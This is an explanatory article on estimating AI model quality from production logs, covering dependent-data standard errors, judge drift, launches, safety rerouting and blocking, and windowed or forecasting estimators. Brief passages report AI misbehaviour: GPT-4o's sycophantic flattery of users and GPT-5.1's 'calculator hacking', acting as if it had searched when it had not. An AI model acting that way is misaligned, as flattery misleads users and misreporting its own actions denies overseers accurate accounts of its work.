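# Non-stationary production logs in model evaluation: standard errors for dependent data and detection of judge drift

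## Production logs, judge scores and the independence assumption

A production log is a record of real requests to a deployed AI model, the model's responses, and the scores that people or other models later gave those responses. Companies estimate how good a model is in actual use by averaging the scores over some weeks of traffic. They attach a standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to be from the true value by chance. The textbook formula for the standard error assumes that the rows of the log are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is seldom true of live traffic. Rows are dependent when, for example, one user sends thirty versions of the same question in an afternoon. The distribution may change when a company launches a new model in the middle of the month or tightens a safety filter, or when the language model that does the scoring is replaced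 by a newer version. Most of the methods for production logs come from economics and factory quality control, where statisticians have long dealt with dependent and shifting data.

### What a row holds

A usable row records the request, the response, the time, the version of the model that answered, and at least one score. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has named fields for a model's input messages, its output messages, and the score an evaluator returned. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a fuller list for statistical work, which includes a prompt identifier, the text of the prompt and response, the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word), the score, and the exact configurations of the scoring model and the model that wrote the response. The list has an optional label for the row's time window but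 no timestamp. This omission matters because resampling runs of neighbouring rows, or charting scores over time, requires knowing the order in which the rows arrived.

The *logging policy* is the model, prompt and settings that produced the logged responses. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for choosing an action; here the action is a whole response.) A log that covers more than a few weeks often contains responses from several policies. In its work on forecasting a model's behaviour before release, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that covers GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. An average over all of those conversations would mix different models and would not describe any one of them.

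A *judge* is a language model that reads a request and a response and returns a numerical score, and it is cheap enough to run on every row. A *trusted label* is a more expensive score that the team treats as the truth. It can be an expert's rating, a later outcome such as whether the customer came back, or a score from a much stronger model. Live requests rarely arrive with a correct answer attached, so hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) recommends sampling live records and running evaluators on them afterwards. In Landesberg and Narayan's main benchmark, the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, which they call "oracle" labels, at roughly sixteen times the price.

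### From judge scores to an estimate

A judge score of 0.8 may not be equivalent to a human reviewer's score of 0.8. A *calibration function* corrects for this with a fitted map from each judge score to the trusted label expected at that score. The *residual* of a labelled row is its trusted label minus the calibration function's prediction.

Suppose a log has eight rows, and reviewers have rated four of them, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rated rows are at the top.

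| Row | Judge score | Trusted label | Calibrated value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.7 | none | 0.55 | none |
| 6 | 0.9 | none | 0.80 | none |
| 7 | 0.9 | none | 0.80 | none |
| 8 | 0.8 | none | 0.55 | none |

The calibrated values come from isotonic regression, the least-squares fit that never decreases as the judge score rises. In order of judge score, the four labels are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The drop from 0.6 to 0.5 breaks this rule, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.55. This pooling leaves the mean of the labelled rows unchanged, so the residuals in the table sum to zero. The fitted map then gives a calibrated value for each unlabelled row. The raw judge scores average 0.79 and the calibrated values average 0.625, so this judge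 scores the model about 0.16 too high on average.

Suppose a reviewer labels a ninth response 0.5 and the judge gave it 0.9. The calibration function predicts 0.8, so the residual is −0.3. A single residual of that size means little because reviewers disagree and responses vary, but a long run of negative residuals would suggest that the calibration function no longer fits.

Landesberg and Narayan use this method with two additions. Their map depends on response length as well as judge score, because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality. They also add the average residual of the labelled rows to the average calibrated value, computing each residual with a map fitted without that row. This correction removes the bias that would otherwise enter the estimate because a map tends to fit its own training rows too well.

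### The usual standard error

Write v₁, …, vₙ for the values in n rows, v̄ for their mean and s for their standard deviation. The usual standard error is

SE = s / √n.

In the example, s is 0.154 and n is 8, so the standard error is 0.054. A log of 8,000 rows with the same spread would have a standard error of 0.0017. If the formula applies, a team could then report a difference of one percentage point between two months with some confidence.

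Whether it applies depends on what went missing on the way to it. The variance of a mean is, in general,

Var(v̄) = (1/n²) × [ the sum of Var(vᵢ) over all rows + twice the sum of Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of different rows ].

If the rows are independent, every covariance is zero and the second sum disappears. If they also share one distribution, each variance equals the same σ², the first sum is nσ², and the expression reduces to σ²/n. Replacing σ with the observed s and taking the square root gives the formula above. Identical distribution also gives every row the same expected value, so there is one number for the average to estimate.

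Calibration adds a second source of error, because the map is fitted to a few labels and would differ with another sample of them. Landesberg and Narayan write the total variance as a sum of two terms. The first is the usual variance, computed from how far each row pushes the estimate up or down instead of from the row's value. For the second, they divide the labelled rows into groups, refit the map with one group left out at a time, and measure how much the estimate moves. In their benchmark, with 1,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them, calibration accounted for about 90% of the total variance. A correction for dependence applied only to the first term would leave most of the uncertainty in that case unchanged.

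### The assumptions of Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan built their framework for the common decision of which model, prompt or settings to ship. In their example, a team ships whichever of two configurations the judge scores higher, then finds that users hate it because the judge had rewarded verbosity. They propose calibrating the judge against a small labelled sample, then using further labels to check whether the calibration still holds for each new configuration or time window.

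The framework can in principle estimate a new model's quality from an old model's log by giving more weight to logged responses that the new model would have been likely to write. On open-ended text, however, the method ordered pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance, even with stabilised weights. The paper recommends generating fresh responses from the new model instead. The current version of the *CJE* library follows this advice, and only a frozen older release still reweights logged responses. A production log is therefore mainly useful for measuring the system that wrote it and for supplying realistic prompts and labelled examples for calibration.

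What makes the framework useful as a reference point is that its authors write their assumptions down, which practitioners who average judge scores mostly do not. Three of them concern the log:

- Requests, responses and judge scores are independent and identically distributed under a fixed logging policy.
- The judge and its rubric are stable over the analysis window, the stretch of time whose rows enter the estimate.
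- The labelled rows are a random subsample, with no hand-picking of interesting cases.

Reusing an old map for a new model or a later month requires a further assumption, that the residuals still average zero there. Fresh labels can test this assumption, but the others are harder to test. According to the library's documentation, the software cannot check whether the labels are a random sample or whether the judge and rubric stayed fixed. The user has to know, which may be difficult when the judge is a commercial model behind an interface. A change in the judge can move its scores even when the responses stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats this as a question of whether the score is a valid measurement.

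Landesberg and Narayan note in their limitations section that launches and safety updates can make the log non-stationary, which can bias the intervals or widen them. They recommend shortening the analysis window and reporting standard errors that allow for dependence, using a block or stationary bootstrap (methods that resample runs of consecutive rows instead of single rows). They also recommend monitoring for judge drift, a change over time in how the judge scores the same response, by testing for shifts in the ranking of rescored items or in the residuals while controlling the share of false alarms among all alarms.

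This advice is sensible, but it comes without evidence of how well it works for judge-scored logs. Landesberg and Narayan report no experiment on any of these remedies, and their appendix presents the dependence-robust standard errors as an optional sensitivity check. Their main benchmark could not have tested the remedies either. It consists of 4,961 opening prompts drawn at random from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models, and five model configurations each answered all of them. These data have no launch partway through and no meaningful time order. The bootstrap resamples whole prompts, which preserves the dependence between responses to the same prompt but ignores any dependence between one prompt and the next. Limited access to production logs may partly explain the lack of experiments, since OpenAI notes that real conversations are private and that outside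 evaluators generally cannot see them.

One of their side experiments comes close to the problem of a changing log. Using 9,999 pairs of responses with a recorded human preference, they varied the make-up of the labelled set but not that of the data to be estimated, in which the response listed first won about 51% of the time. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when the first response won only 30% of the labelled pairs, and 0.14 too high when it won 70%. A team that calibrates on January's labels and applies the result to a March log with a different mix of good and bad responses could meet the same bias, and no standard error would reveal it. An older correction, based on the judge's false positive and false negative rates, kept its average bias below 0.007 in the same test, but it was much less precise when the two sets matched. It also needs those error rates to stay constant, so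 a new judge version would undermine it too.

### Dependent rows and moving means

The entry "Temporal dependence and logger drift" in the limitations section combines two failures that need different treatment. A series is *stationary* if a stretch of a given length has the same joint distribution regardless of when it begins. In a stationary log, a hundred consecutive rows from Monday and a hundred from three weeks later follow the same probabilities, including the probabilities of patterns across rows. *Serial dependence* is correlation between rows that are near each other in time, and a stationary series can have plenty of it.

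Suppose a judge marks each response in a log as a pass (1) or a fail (0). Half of all rows pass in the long run, and each row repeats the previous row's result with probability 0.9, as might happen when users send batches of similar requests. Nothing about this system changes over time, so the average over 10,000 rows estimates a well-defined quantity, the long-run pass rate of 0.5. But the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring rows, 0.64 between rows two apart, 0.51 between rows three apart, and so on. Together, these correlations make the variance of the mean about nine times what the usual formula gives, because that formula assumes independent rows. The correct standard error is 0.015, but the formula gives 0.005, so the resulting confidence interval is a third as wide as it should be.

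Suppose 10,000 rows are fully independent of one another, with a model launch exactly halfway through. Each response passes with probability 0.8 before the launch and 0.6 after it. The average will be close to 0.70, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.0046, which is nearly right (the exact value is 0.0045). The 95% interval, from about 0.691 to 0.709, is valid for the average pass rate over those particular rows, but it contains neither 0.8 nor 0.6. Reading it as the quality of the current system overstates that quality by ten percentage points, and collecting more rows in the same proportion only narrows the interval around 0.70. The arithmetic would be identical if the model had stayed the same and a stricter judge had been introduced halfway through, although the right response would then be to fix the measurement and leave the model unchanged.

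Changes of this size are not unusual. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of GPT-5.4, had enough categories of behaviour whose production rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more to score its forecasts on them as a group.

A real log may well have both problems, and they are hard to tell apart from the data alone. If the 10,000 rows from the launch example were pooled, the correlation between neighbours would be near 0.05 even though the rows are independent. It would fade only slowly with distance, because nearby rows tend to come from the same side of the launch. A shift in the mean therefore looks like weak, very persistent dependence under any method that assumes stationarity. Conversely, a long spell of dependent low scores can look like an unrecorded launch.

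## How launches, safety updates and users change a log

Scores alone seldom identify what changed in a log, so it helps to split each row into the steps that produced it. A user sends a request x, the deployed system returns a response a, the judge gives the pair a score s, and for a few rows a reviewer supplies a trusted label y. The probability of a complete row on day t is a product of four factors:

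pₜ(x, a, s, y) = pₜ(x) × pₜ(a | x) × pₜ(s | x, a) × pₜ(y | x, a).

The vertical bar means "given", and the factors are:

- the request factor, pₜ(x), which is the mix of requests that users send that day;
- the response factor, pₜ(a | x), which is the logging policy;
- the judge factor, pₜ(s | x, a), which describes how the judge scores a given response;
- the label factor, pₜ(y | x, a), which describes how reviewers label a given response.

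The label factor leaves out s, which is correct only if reviewers do not see the judge's score and do not share the judge's mistakes about a particular response. Landesberg and Narayan also treat the judge score and the trusted label as parallel measurements of one response. A log can be stationary only if all four factors stay fixed.

Mean quality and the mean judge score both depend on the requests and the responses. Mean quality also depends on the labelling standard, and the mean judge score on the judge. The calibration function depends on all four factors, because the label to expect at a score of 0.9 depends on which responses currently score 0.9. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 both to good answers, which reviewers also label 0.9, and to long wrong ones, which they label 0.2. If long wrong answers make up 10% of the responses at that score, the correct calibrated value is 0.83. If a new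 model raises their share to 30%, the correct value falls to 0.69, although neither the judge nor the reviewers have changed. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, a calibration function fitted to one configuration's responses still worked for a near-copy, a premium model and a version with a different prompt, but it overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful configuration by 0.31.

| Event | What moves first | Field that would date it |
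|---|---|---|
| New model, system prompt or default setting | Responses | Model version, prompt version, settings |
| Staged rollout | Responses, in shares that change daily | Version that answered each row |
| Safety rerouting | Responses to some requests | Model that answered, beside the model requested |
| Safety blocking | Which rows the log contains | Error codes and counts of unanswered requests |
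| Serving fault | Responses on some machines or in some sessions | Hardware, session identifier |
| New users or new uses | Requests | Account type, product, topic |
| New judge model or rubric | Judge scores | Judge version and judge prompt |
| Revised standard of good behaviour | Trusted labels | Version of the labelling guidelines |

### A running example

An invented log covers 60 days with 200 scored rows a day, 12,000 in all. Each row has a calibrated value between 0 and 1, and the values have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the day's mean. On day 31 the company launches a new model, and mean quality rises from 0.70 to 0.76. The pooled mean is 0.73, with a usual standard error of 0.0018, but neither model has a mean quality of 0.73. The mean of a single day has a standard error of 0.2/√200, or 0.014, if the rows are independent.

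Other events could have produced the same step. If the old model averages 0.80 on easy requests and 0.50 on hard ones, its mean rises from 0.70 to 0.76 when easy requests go from two thirds of traffic to 87%. A more lenient judge that adds 0.06 to every calibrated value raises the mean by the same amount. A revised labelling standard would leave the judge scores unchanged at first, but the calibrated values would change once the team refitted its calibration function to the new labels.

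### Launches and staged rollouts

Companies often test a new model on a small share of traffic and then widen the share over hours or days. While a share wₜ of day t's requests goes to the new model, the response factor is a mixture:

pₜ(a | x) = (1 − wₜ) × p_old(a | x) + wₜ × p_new(a | x).

In the running example, the expected daily mean would then be 0.70 + 0.06wₜ. If the share rose through 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on days 31 to 35, the expected means would be 0.706, 0.715, 0.730, 0.745 and 0.760. The first day's increase of 0.006 is less than half the standard error of a daily mean, so a chart of averages wouldn't reveal when the rollout started. The variance wouldn't reveal the start either, because mixing two groups whose means differ by 0.06 adds at most 0.0009 to a variance of 0.04. If each row records which version answered it, the team can separate the two groups.

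OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 involved several such changes within a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a small number of users first tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was too sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

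A log of that week contains responses from the old model, the new model, and the new model under amended instructions, with two periods of mixing. The name "GPT-4o" would not distinguish them, because OpenAI had released five major updates under that name in about a year. OpenAI also had not proactively announced this update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. After the rollback, it planned an optional "alpha" phase for people who want to test models before launch. Volunteers probably send different requests from everyone else. If so, comparing the two versions' rows would mix the response factor with the request factor.

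GPT-5 made the mixture of models in a log permanent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chooses between them for each request. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as users switching models, so each model's share of requests can change without a launch. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over, so the model that produced a row can depend on how many requests the same user had already made.

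Some changes are too small to count as launches. *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht's account of evaluation at Airbnb, describes patches, which are small sets of extra weights that each correct one bug. A patch takes under an hour to train on one graphics processor, and the whole cycle, including a trial release with automatic rollback, fits within a day. A team working at this pace could change its logging policy several times a week.

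A launch can also make one kind of misbehaviour more common and another less common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI applied automated graders to successive versions of GPT-5 Thinking. With GPT-5.1, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 cases per 100,000 responses, while "violent wrongdoing" fell from 35.2 to 19.7. These changes would partly cancel out in a single average over all kinds of misbehaviour. Hateful content then fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 39.0 with GPT-5.4.

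### Safety updates: refusals, rerouting and missing rows

A safety update can make a model refuse more requests. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes training GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for stealing credentials. OpenAI also added classifiers that flag signs of suspicious activity, and warned that they might affect legitimate security work while it calibrated them. The system's behaviour could therefore keep changing after the announcement. A refusal still adds a row to the log, and its score depends on the rubric. It will probably score low if the judge is scoring helpfulness but may get full marks for compliance with policy, so two teams with the same log could disagree about whether the update improved the product.

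Rerouting sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had begun testing the system. It rerouted individual messages, and each switch was temporary. One conversation in the log may therefore alternate between models depending on the subject of the messages.

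Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applied a similar rule to cybersecurity. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), when a classifier flags a conversation, the whole request goes to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. The model field in the response log shows the switch, so a team that stores only the name of the model it requested will miss it. Repeated flags can send all of an account's requests to the weaker model until the user resolves the flags or the restriction lapses. During that time, even the account's harmless requests get weaker answers, which makes its rows resemble one another for a reason unrelated to their content. Vaughan also notes dozens of reports that ordinary development work set off the classifier.

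Blocking is harder to notice because it removes rows from the log. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that, for models the company rates as posing high or critical cybersecurity risk, a blocked API request returns an error code instead of a response. If the response is being streamed, the error can arrive partway through. A pipeline that scores the fragment will record a poor answer, while one that discards errors will record nothing. OpenAI may also suspend access if suspicious traffic passes a threshold. If the customer has not given each user a separate identifier, the suspension can cover the whole organisation, which would leave a gap of days in the log.

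Suppose a row with quality v has probability r of surviving into the log. Then

mean of logged rows = mean of all rows + Cov(r, v) / (mean of r).

The logged average is too high whenever the system tends to drop requests that it would have answered badly. Suppose 950 of 1,000 requests are ordinary and average 0.72, and the other 50 are security questions that average 0.32. The overall mean is 0.70. If a safety update blocks all 50 security questions, the logged mean rises to 0.72, although no response has improved. This rise of 0.02 is a third of the gain from the launch in the running example. If a team scores each blocked request as zero, the mean falls to 0.684. Either choice is defensible, but a team can choose between them only if it has kept a count of blocked requests.

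Blocked users may also try again, which changes the requests in the log. OpenAI explains on a help page that some users can resend a request delayed by the GPT-5.6 checks to a faster, less capable model. It also advises users whose content it has withheld to narrow the request and leave out unnecessary detail. A log may then contain the original request with a weaker model's answer, or a milder request that the stronger model answered.

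Rows also go missing for reasons unrelated to safety. For its study of GPT-5-series traffic, OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also excludes temporary chats, enterprise accounts, programming-interface traffic and conversations with file attachments. These exclusions don't bias a comparison over time if the share and content of the excluded traffic stay constant. But if users began attaching files to their hardest questions, those questions would leave the sample and measured quality would rise.

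### Serving faults and overlapping changes

The response factor can change even when the model's weights stay the same, because responses also depend on the machines and software that run the model. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the output of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that one bug affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September, with a growing impact from 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that this bug, a routing error, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug corrupted the output of several models for four to nine days, and a compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

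Such a fault could easily go unnoticed in a small log. The running example has about eight rows an hour, so a fault in 16% of one hour's requests would affect one or two rows. If the fault lasted all day and lowered the quality of each affected response by 0.2, the daily mean would fall by 0.032, a little over two standard errors. That would be noticeable, but a team that watches many such averages will see changes that large by chance fairly often. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs differed between them, but a customer's log is unlikely to record which hardware served a request.

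Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a more tangled episode in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from users to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high, which shortened delays but also the model's thinking.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.
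- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail, and text between tool calls to 25 words.

Between 4 March and 20 April, a Claude Code log would cover six periods: lower effort, lower effort with the bug, the bug alone, neither, the length limit, and none of the three. Comparing March with April would average over most of them. The session bug also made rows dependent, since every later turn of an affected session had the same fault. It mainly affected people who left their work and came back, so its effect on an average depended on how many users worked that way.

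The length limit took effect on the same day that a new model, Opus 4.7, launched, so comparing the days before and after could not separate their effects. Anthropic separated them by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Such a limit can also lower the scores from a judge that favours long answers.

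The episode suggests that changes are hard to recognise from the data alone. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could hardly distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its internal use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Teams outside the company usually have less information. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice of 27 October, names three affected services but otherwise says only that OpenAI is investigating. A team can mark the time of the notice in its log, but cannot tell from it whether the answers got worse.

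### Changes in who asks and what they ask

Users can change a log while the system stays the same. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. In later work on production traffic, OpenAI lists other causes of change, including new third-party tools, world events, seasonal patterns, and privacy updates that alter which conversations are available for study.

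One comparison in the GPT-5-series study isolates the effect of users' requests. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 continue two sets of real conversations in the same simulated environment, one from the period when GPT-5.2 was in use and the other from GPT-5.4's own deployment. The model and environment were the same, so any difference in the rate of misbehaviour came from the conversations or from sampling error. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the largest difference for any category was a factor of about 2.5. For rare misbehaviour, a few months' change in what users write can therefore change its rate as much as many launches do.

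The study also compared changes within one model's deployment with changes between deployments. For the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within a deployment. The categories that varied most changed more between deployments, so the largest changes still tended to come with a new model. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, so users cannot account for all of the variation within them. Because rates can change within a deployment, a team that splits its log only at launch dates should not assume that each piece is stationary.

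Older requests seem to predict current behaviour less well. When the researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the estimated rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Age is only one possible reason, because WildChat's users received free access in return for publishing their conversations and may not resemble ordinary customers.

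The request and response factors are also harder to separate in a long conversation. By the user's third message, the model's input includes its own first two answers, so a new model changes the later requests as well as the responses to them. Users also adapt to what a model can do, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) names as a major concern for its method. If a better model attracts harder questions, its average score may stay level or fall.

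### Changes to the judge and to the standard

The judge factor can move when a team edits the judge's prompt, even if the model behind it stays the same. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, measured the effects of editing prompts for both the judge and the models under test. The researchers first kept the judge prompt fixed and made the required output format less explicit in the instructions to the models under test. This changed the response factor, with serious format violations rising from 8 to 34 of 48 outputs and the mean score falling from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10.

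ChatGPT then scored the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three versions of the judge. The mean score was 0 under the original version, 8 under the next and 10 under the last. The original judge found a serious format violation in all eight outputs, and the later versions found none. This shows that editing a judge can reverse its verdict on identical text, but eight outputs from one model are too few to show how large such shifts usually are, and a judge that gives every output zero is an extreme case. The study recommends keeping the judge version fixed and never pooling scores from different versions.

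Judges also vary when nobody edits them. At Airbnb, Saberidokht found that the same judge's results moved by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the team was looking for improvements of 1% to 3%. When the team regenerated reference answers written by a language model, about three quarters of them changed. Airbnb now stores each score and reuses it when the same output recurs under the same judge configuration. This makes comparisons repeatable, but if a provider replaced the model without changing its name, repeated outputs would keep the old judge's scores while new outputs received the new judge's, and the configuration field would not distinguish them.

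The label factor changes when people revise their idea of a good response. Before the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. A team that used user approval as its trusted label might well have recorded an improvement. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its review process and decided that personality and reliability problems could block a launch.

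New behaviour can also require a team to revise its labelling scheme. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A labelling scheme written before GPT-5.1 would have had no category for this. After a team adds one, the total measured rate of misbehaviour may rise because reviewers now count something they previously passed over. The team can measure how much of the rise comes from the new guidelines by using them to relabel a random sample of older responses, if it has kept their full text.

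## What a changing log can estimate

When the rows of a log come from more than one distribution, a team has to decide what its average is meant to estimate. There are three common targets:

- the *window average*, the mean quality of the responses that users received while the log was running;
- the *current value*, the mean quality of the system as it is now;
- the *future value*, the mean quality over some coming period, such as next month.

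In a stationary log, the window average, the current value and the future average are equal, so the textbook formula does not distinguish them. Suppose the running example has a steady improvement instead of a launch, with mean quality rising by 0.002 a day, from 0.70 at the start to 0.82 at the end of day 60. The window average is then 0.76 and the current value is 0.82. If the rise continues, the average over the next 30 days will be 0.85. The mean of all 12,000 rows will be close to 0.76, with a standard error of 0.0018, which puts it about 33 standard errors below the current value and about 49 below the next month's average.

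The standard error of 0.0018 is correct for the window average but useless for the other two targets, because it does not account for any difference between the estimate's expected value and the quantity the team wanted.

The right target depends on the decision. A company that must report to a customer on last quarter's service needs the window average, while an engineer considering a rollback needs the current value. The window average also depends on whether rows or days are weighted equally. If traffic had doubled after the day-31 launch in the original example, the average would be 0.74 over rows and 0.73 over days.

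### How many days to average

The simplest estimate of the current value is the mean of the last w days. In the drifting log those rows are w/2 days old on average, so the estimate is too low by 0.002 × w/2, or 0.001w. Its variance is 0.04/(200w), or 0.0002/w, if the rows are independent. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

MSE(w) = 0.000001w² + 0.0002/w.

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives w³ = 100, so the best window is about 4.6 days.

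| Window | Bias (too low by) | Standard error | Root mean squared error | 95% intervals that contain the current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.001 | 0.0141 | 0.0142 | 95% |
| 2 days | 0.002 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 95% |
| 5 days | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.0081 | 88% |
| 14 days | 0.014 | 0.0038 | 0.0145 | 4% |
| 60 days | 0.060 | 0.0018 | 0.0600 | 0% |

The last column gives the *coverage* of the interval, the share of repeated samples in which it would contain the true value. The five-day window has the smallest error, but its interval is not valid because the bias is already most of a standard error. A team that needs a valid interval would have to use a shorter window and accept a noisier estimate.

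The best window, in days, is the cube root of 2σ²/(md²), where d is the drift per day, m is the number of rows per day and σ is the standard deviation. Because of the cube root, the window is fairly insensitive to these inputs. If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be 21.5 days. If instead dependence between rows multiplied the variance by nine, as in the earlier pass-or-fail log, the best window would be 9.7 days.

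*When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) derives the same trade-off for recommendation systems. It assumes that a policy's value changes by at most k from one row to the next. The mean of all t rows can then have a bias of up to k(t − 1)/2, which grows with the log. Using only the latest τ rows limits the bias to k(τ − 1)/2. The paper's other estimator uses exponential decay, which multiplies a row's weight by a constant below one for each step of age. In the running example, a daily factor of two thirds gives the same bias and variance as a five-day window, so the two estimators perform about equally under steady drift.

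They tested both on simulated users whose tastes changed over a million interactions, with data from the music site LastFM and the bookmarking site Delicious. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths.

| Data and type of change | All rows | Sliding window | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, gradual | 6.029 | 1.709 | 1.541 |
| LastFM, abrupt | 7.787 | 3.041 | 2.981 |
| LastFM, none | 1.183 | 1.657 | 1.408 |
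| Delicious, gradual | 0.312 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| Delicious, abrupt | 0.469 | 0.268 | 0.218 |
| Delicious, none | 0.022 | 0.058 | 0.070 |

Discarding or discounting old rows cut the error by a factor of about two to four when tastes changed, and raised it when they did not. These gains are probably optimistic, because Jagerman and colleagues chose the window lengths that minimized error against the true values, which are known only in a simulation. They also tried an adaptive version, which estimates the speed of change from the difference between two moving averages. This estimate is noisy when there are few rows. In the running example, two successive five-day means would give a drift estimate of 0.002 a day with a standard error of 0.0018, so the chosen window would fluctuate a lot.

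### Using old rows only as a prediction

A window mixes old scores directly into the estimate, and their bias comes with them. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, avoid this by using old rows only to train a model that predicts scores. If the system under evaluation also wrote the new rows, their estimate of its current value is

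average prediction over the new rows + average of (actual score − predicted score) over the new rows whose scores are known.

Errors in the prediction enter the two averages with opposite signs and cancel on average, so a poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The full method also fits an intercept and a slope that relate the new scores to the old predictions. Fitting them introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to the number of new rows.

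Landesberg and Narayan's corrected estimate has the same form, with the calibration function as the prediction and trusted labels as the actual scores. A team could therefore fit its calibration function to several months of labels and compute the correction from this week's labels alone. If the older calibration function predicts an average of 0.78 for this week's rows, and 100 new labels have an average residual of +0.04, the corrected estimate is 0.82. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the labels have one of 0.20, the new labels contribute a standard error of 0.010, compared with 0.020 for a plain average of those labels.

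Liu and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from about 2,000 users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. Confidence intervals from sliding windows had poor coverage even when the window reached back only one period. Confidence intervals that used old ratings only as predictions had the desired coverage, and the version with the fitted intercept and slope gave the narrowest valid intervals. The experiment was favourable to the method because the times of change were known and the data came from a random policy, which no company would use to choose its answers.

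### Forecasting next month's value

Estimating a future value requires an assumption about how the past continues. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) treats the sequence of past estimates as a time series and forecasts its next point. It uses ARIMA, a standard family of models that predicts a series from its own recent values, changes and errors. Such a forecast can extend a trend, while an average of past values always lags behind it.

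A test on marketing data from three large companies' websites compared one-step forecasts with the average of all earlier data. Where the data changed a lot, forecasting roughly halved the root mean squared error, from 0.0068 to 0.0033. Where they changed mildly, the error fell from 0.00029 to 0.00025, and where they hardly changed, both methods had an error of 0.012. But an average of the entire past is a weak baseline for data that drift over three years, and a recent window would have been a fairer one. Forecasting one step ahead is also much easier than forecasting a month ahead.

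In the running example, a straight line fitted to the 60 daily means would predict 0.85 for next month, with a standard error of 0.005. It would also estimate the current value with a standard error of 0.0037, less than half the error of the best window. Both figures depend on the trend being straight. If the improvement stopped on day 60, which no one could have predicted from the log, next month's value would be 0.82 and the forecast would be about six standard errors too high.

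Calendar patterns may be a safer basis for prediction than trends. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives weight to past rows that share a feature with the target date, such as the weekday or season. To predict rewards next Monday, the method uses the logged Mondays and a fitted regression that accounts for other changes since then. Finer features reduce the bias but leave fewer matching rows. In simulations, the method tracked a yearly cycle better than competing methods, but it had no advantage when the calendar explained little of the variation in rewards.

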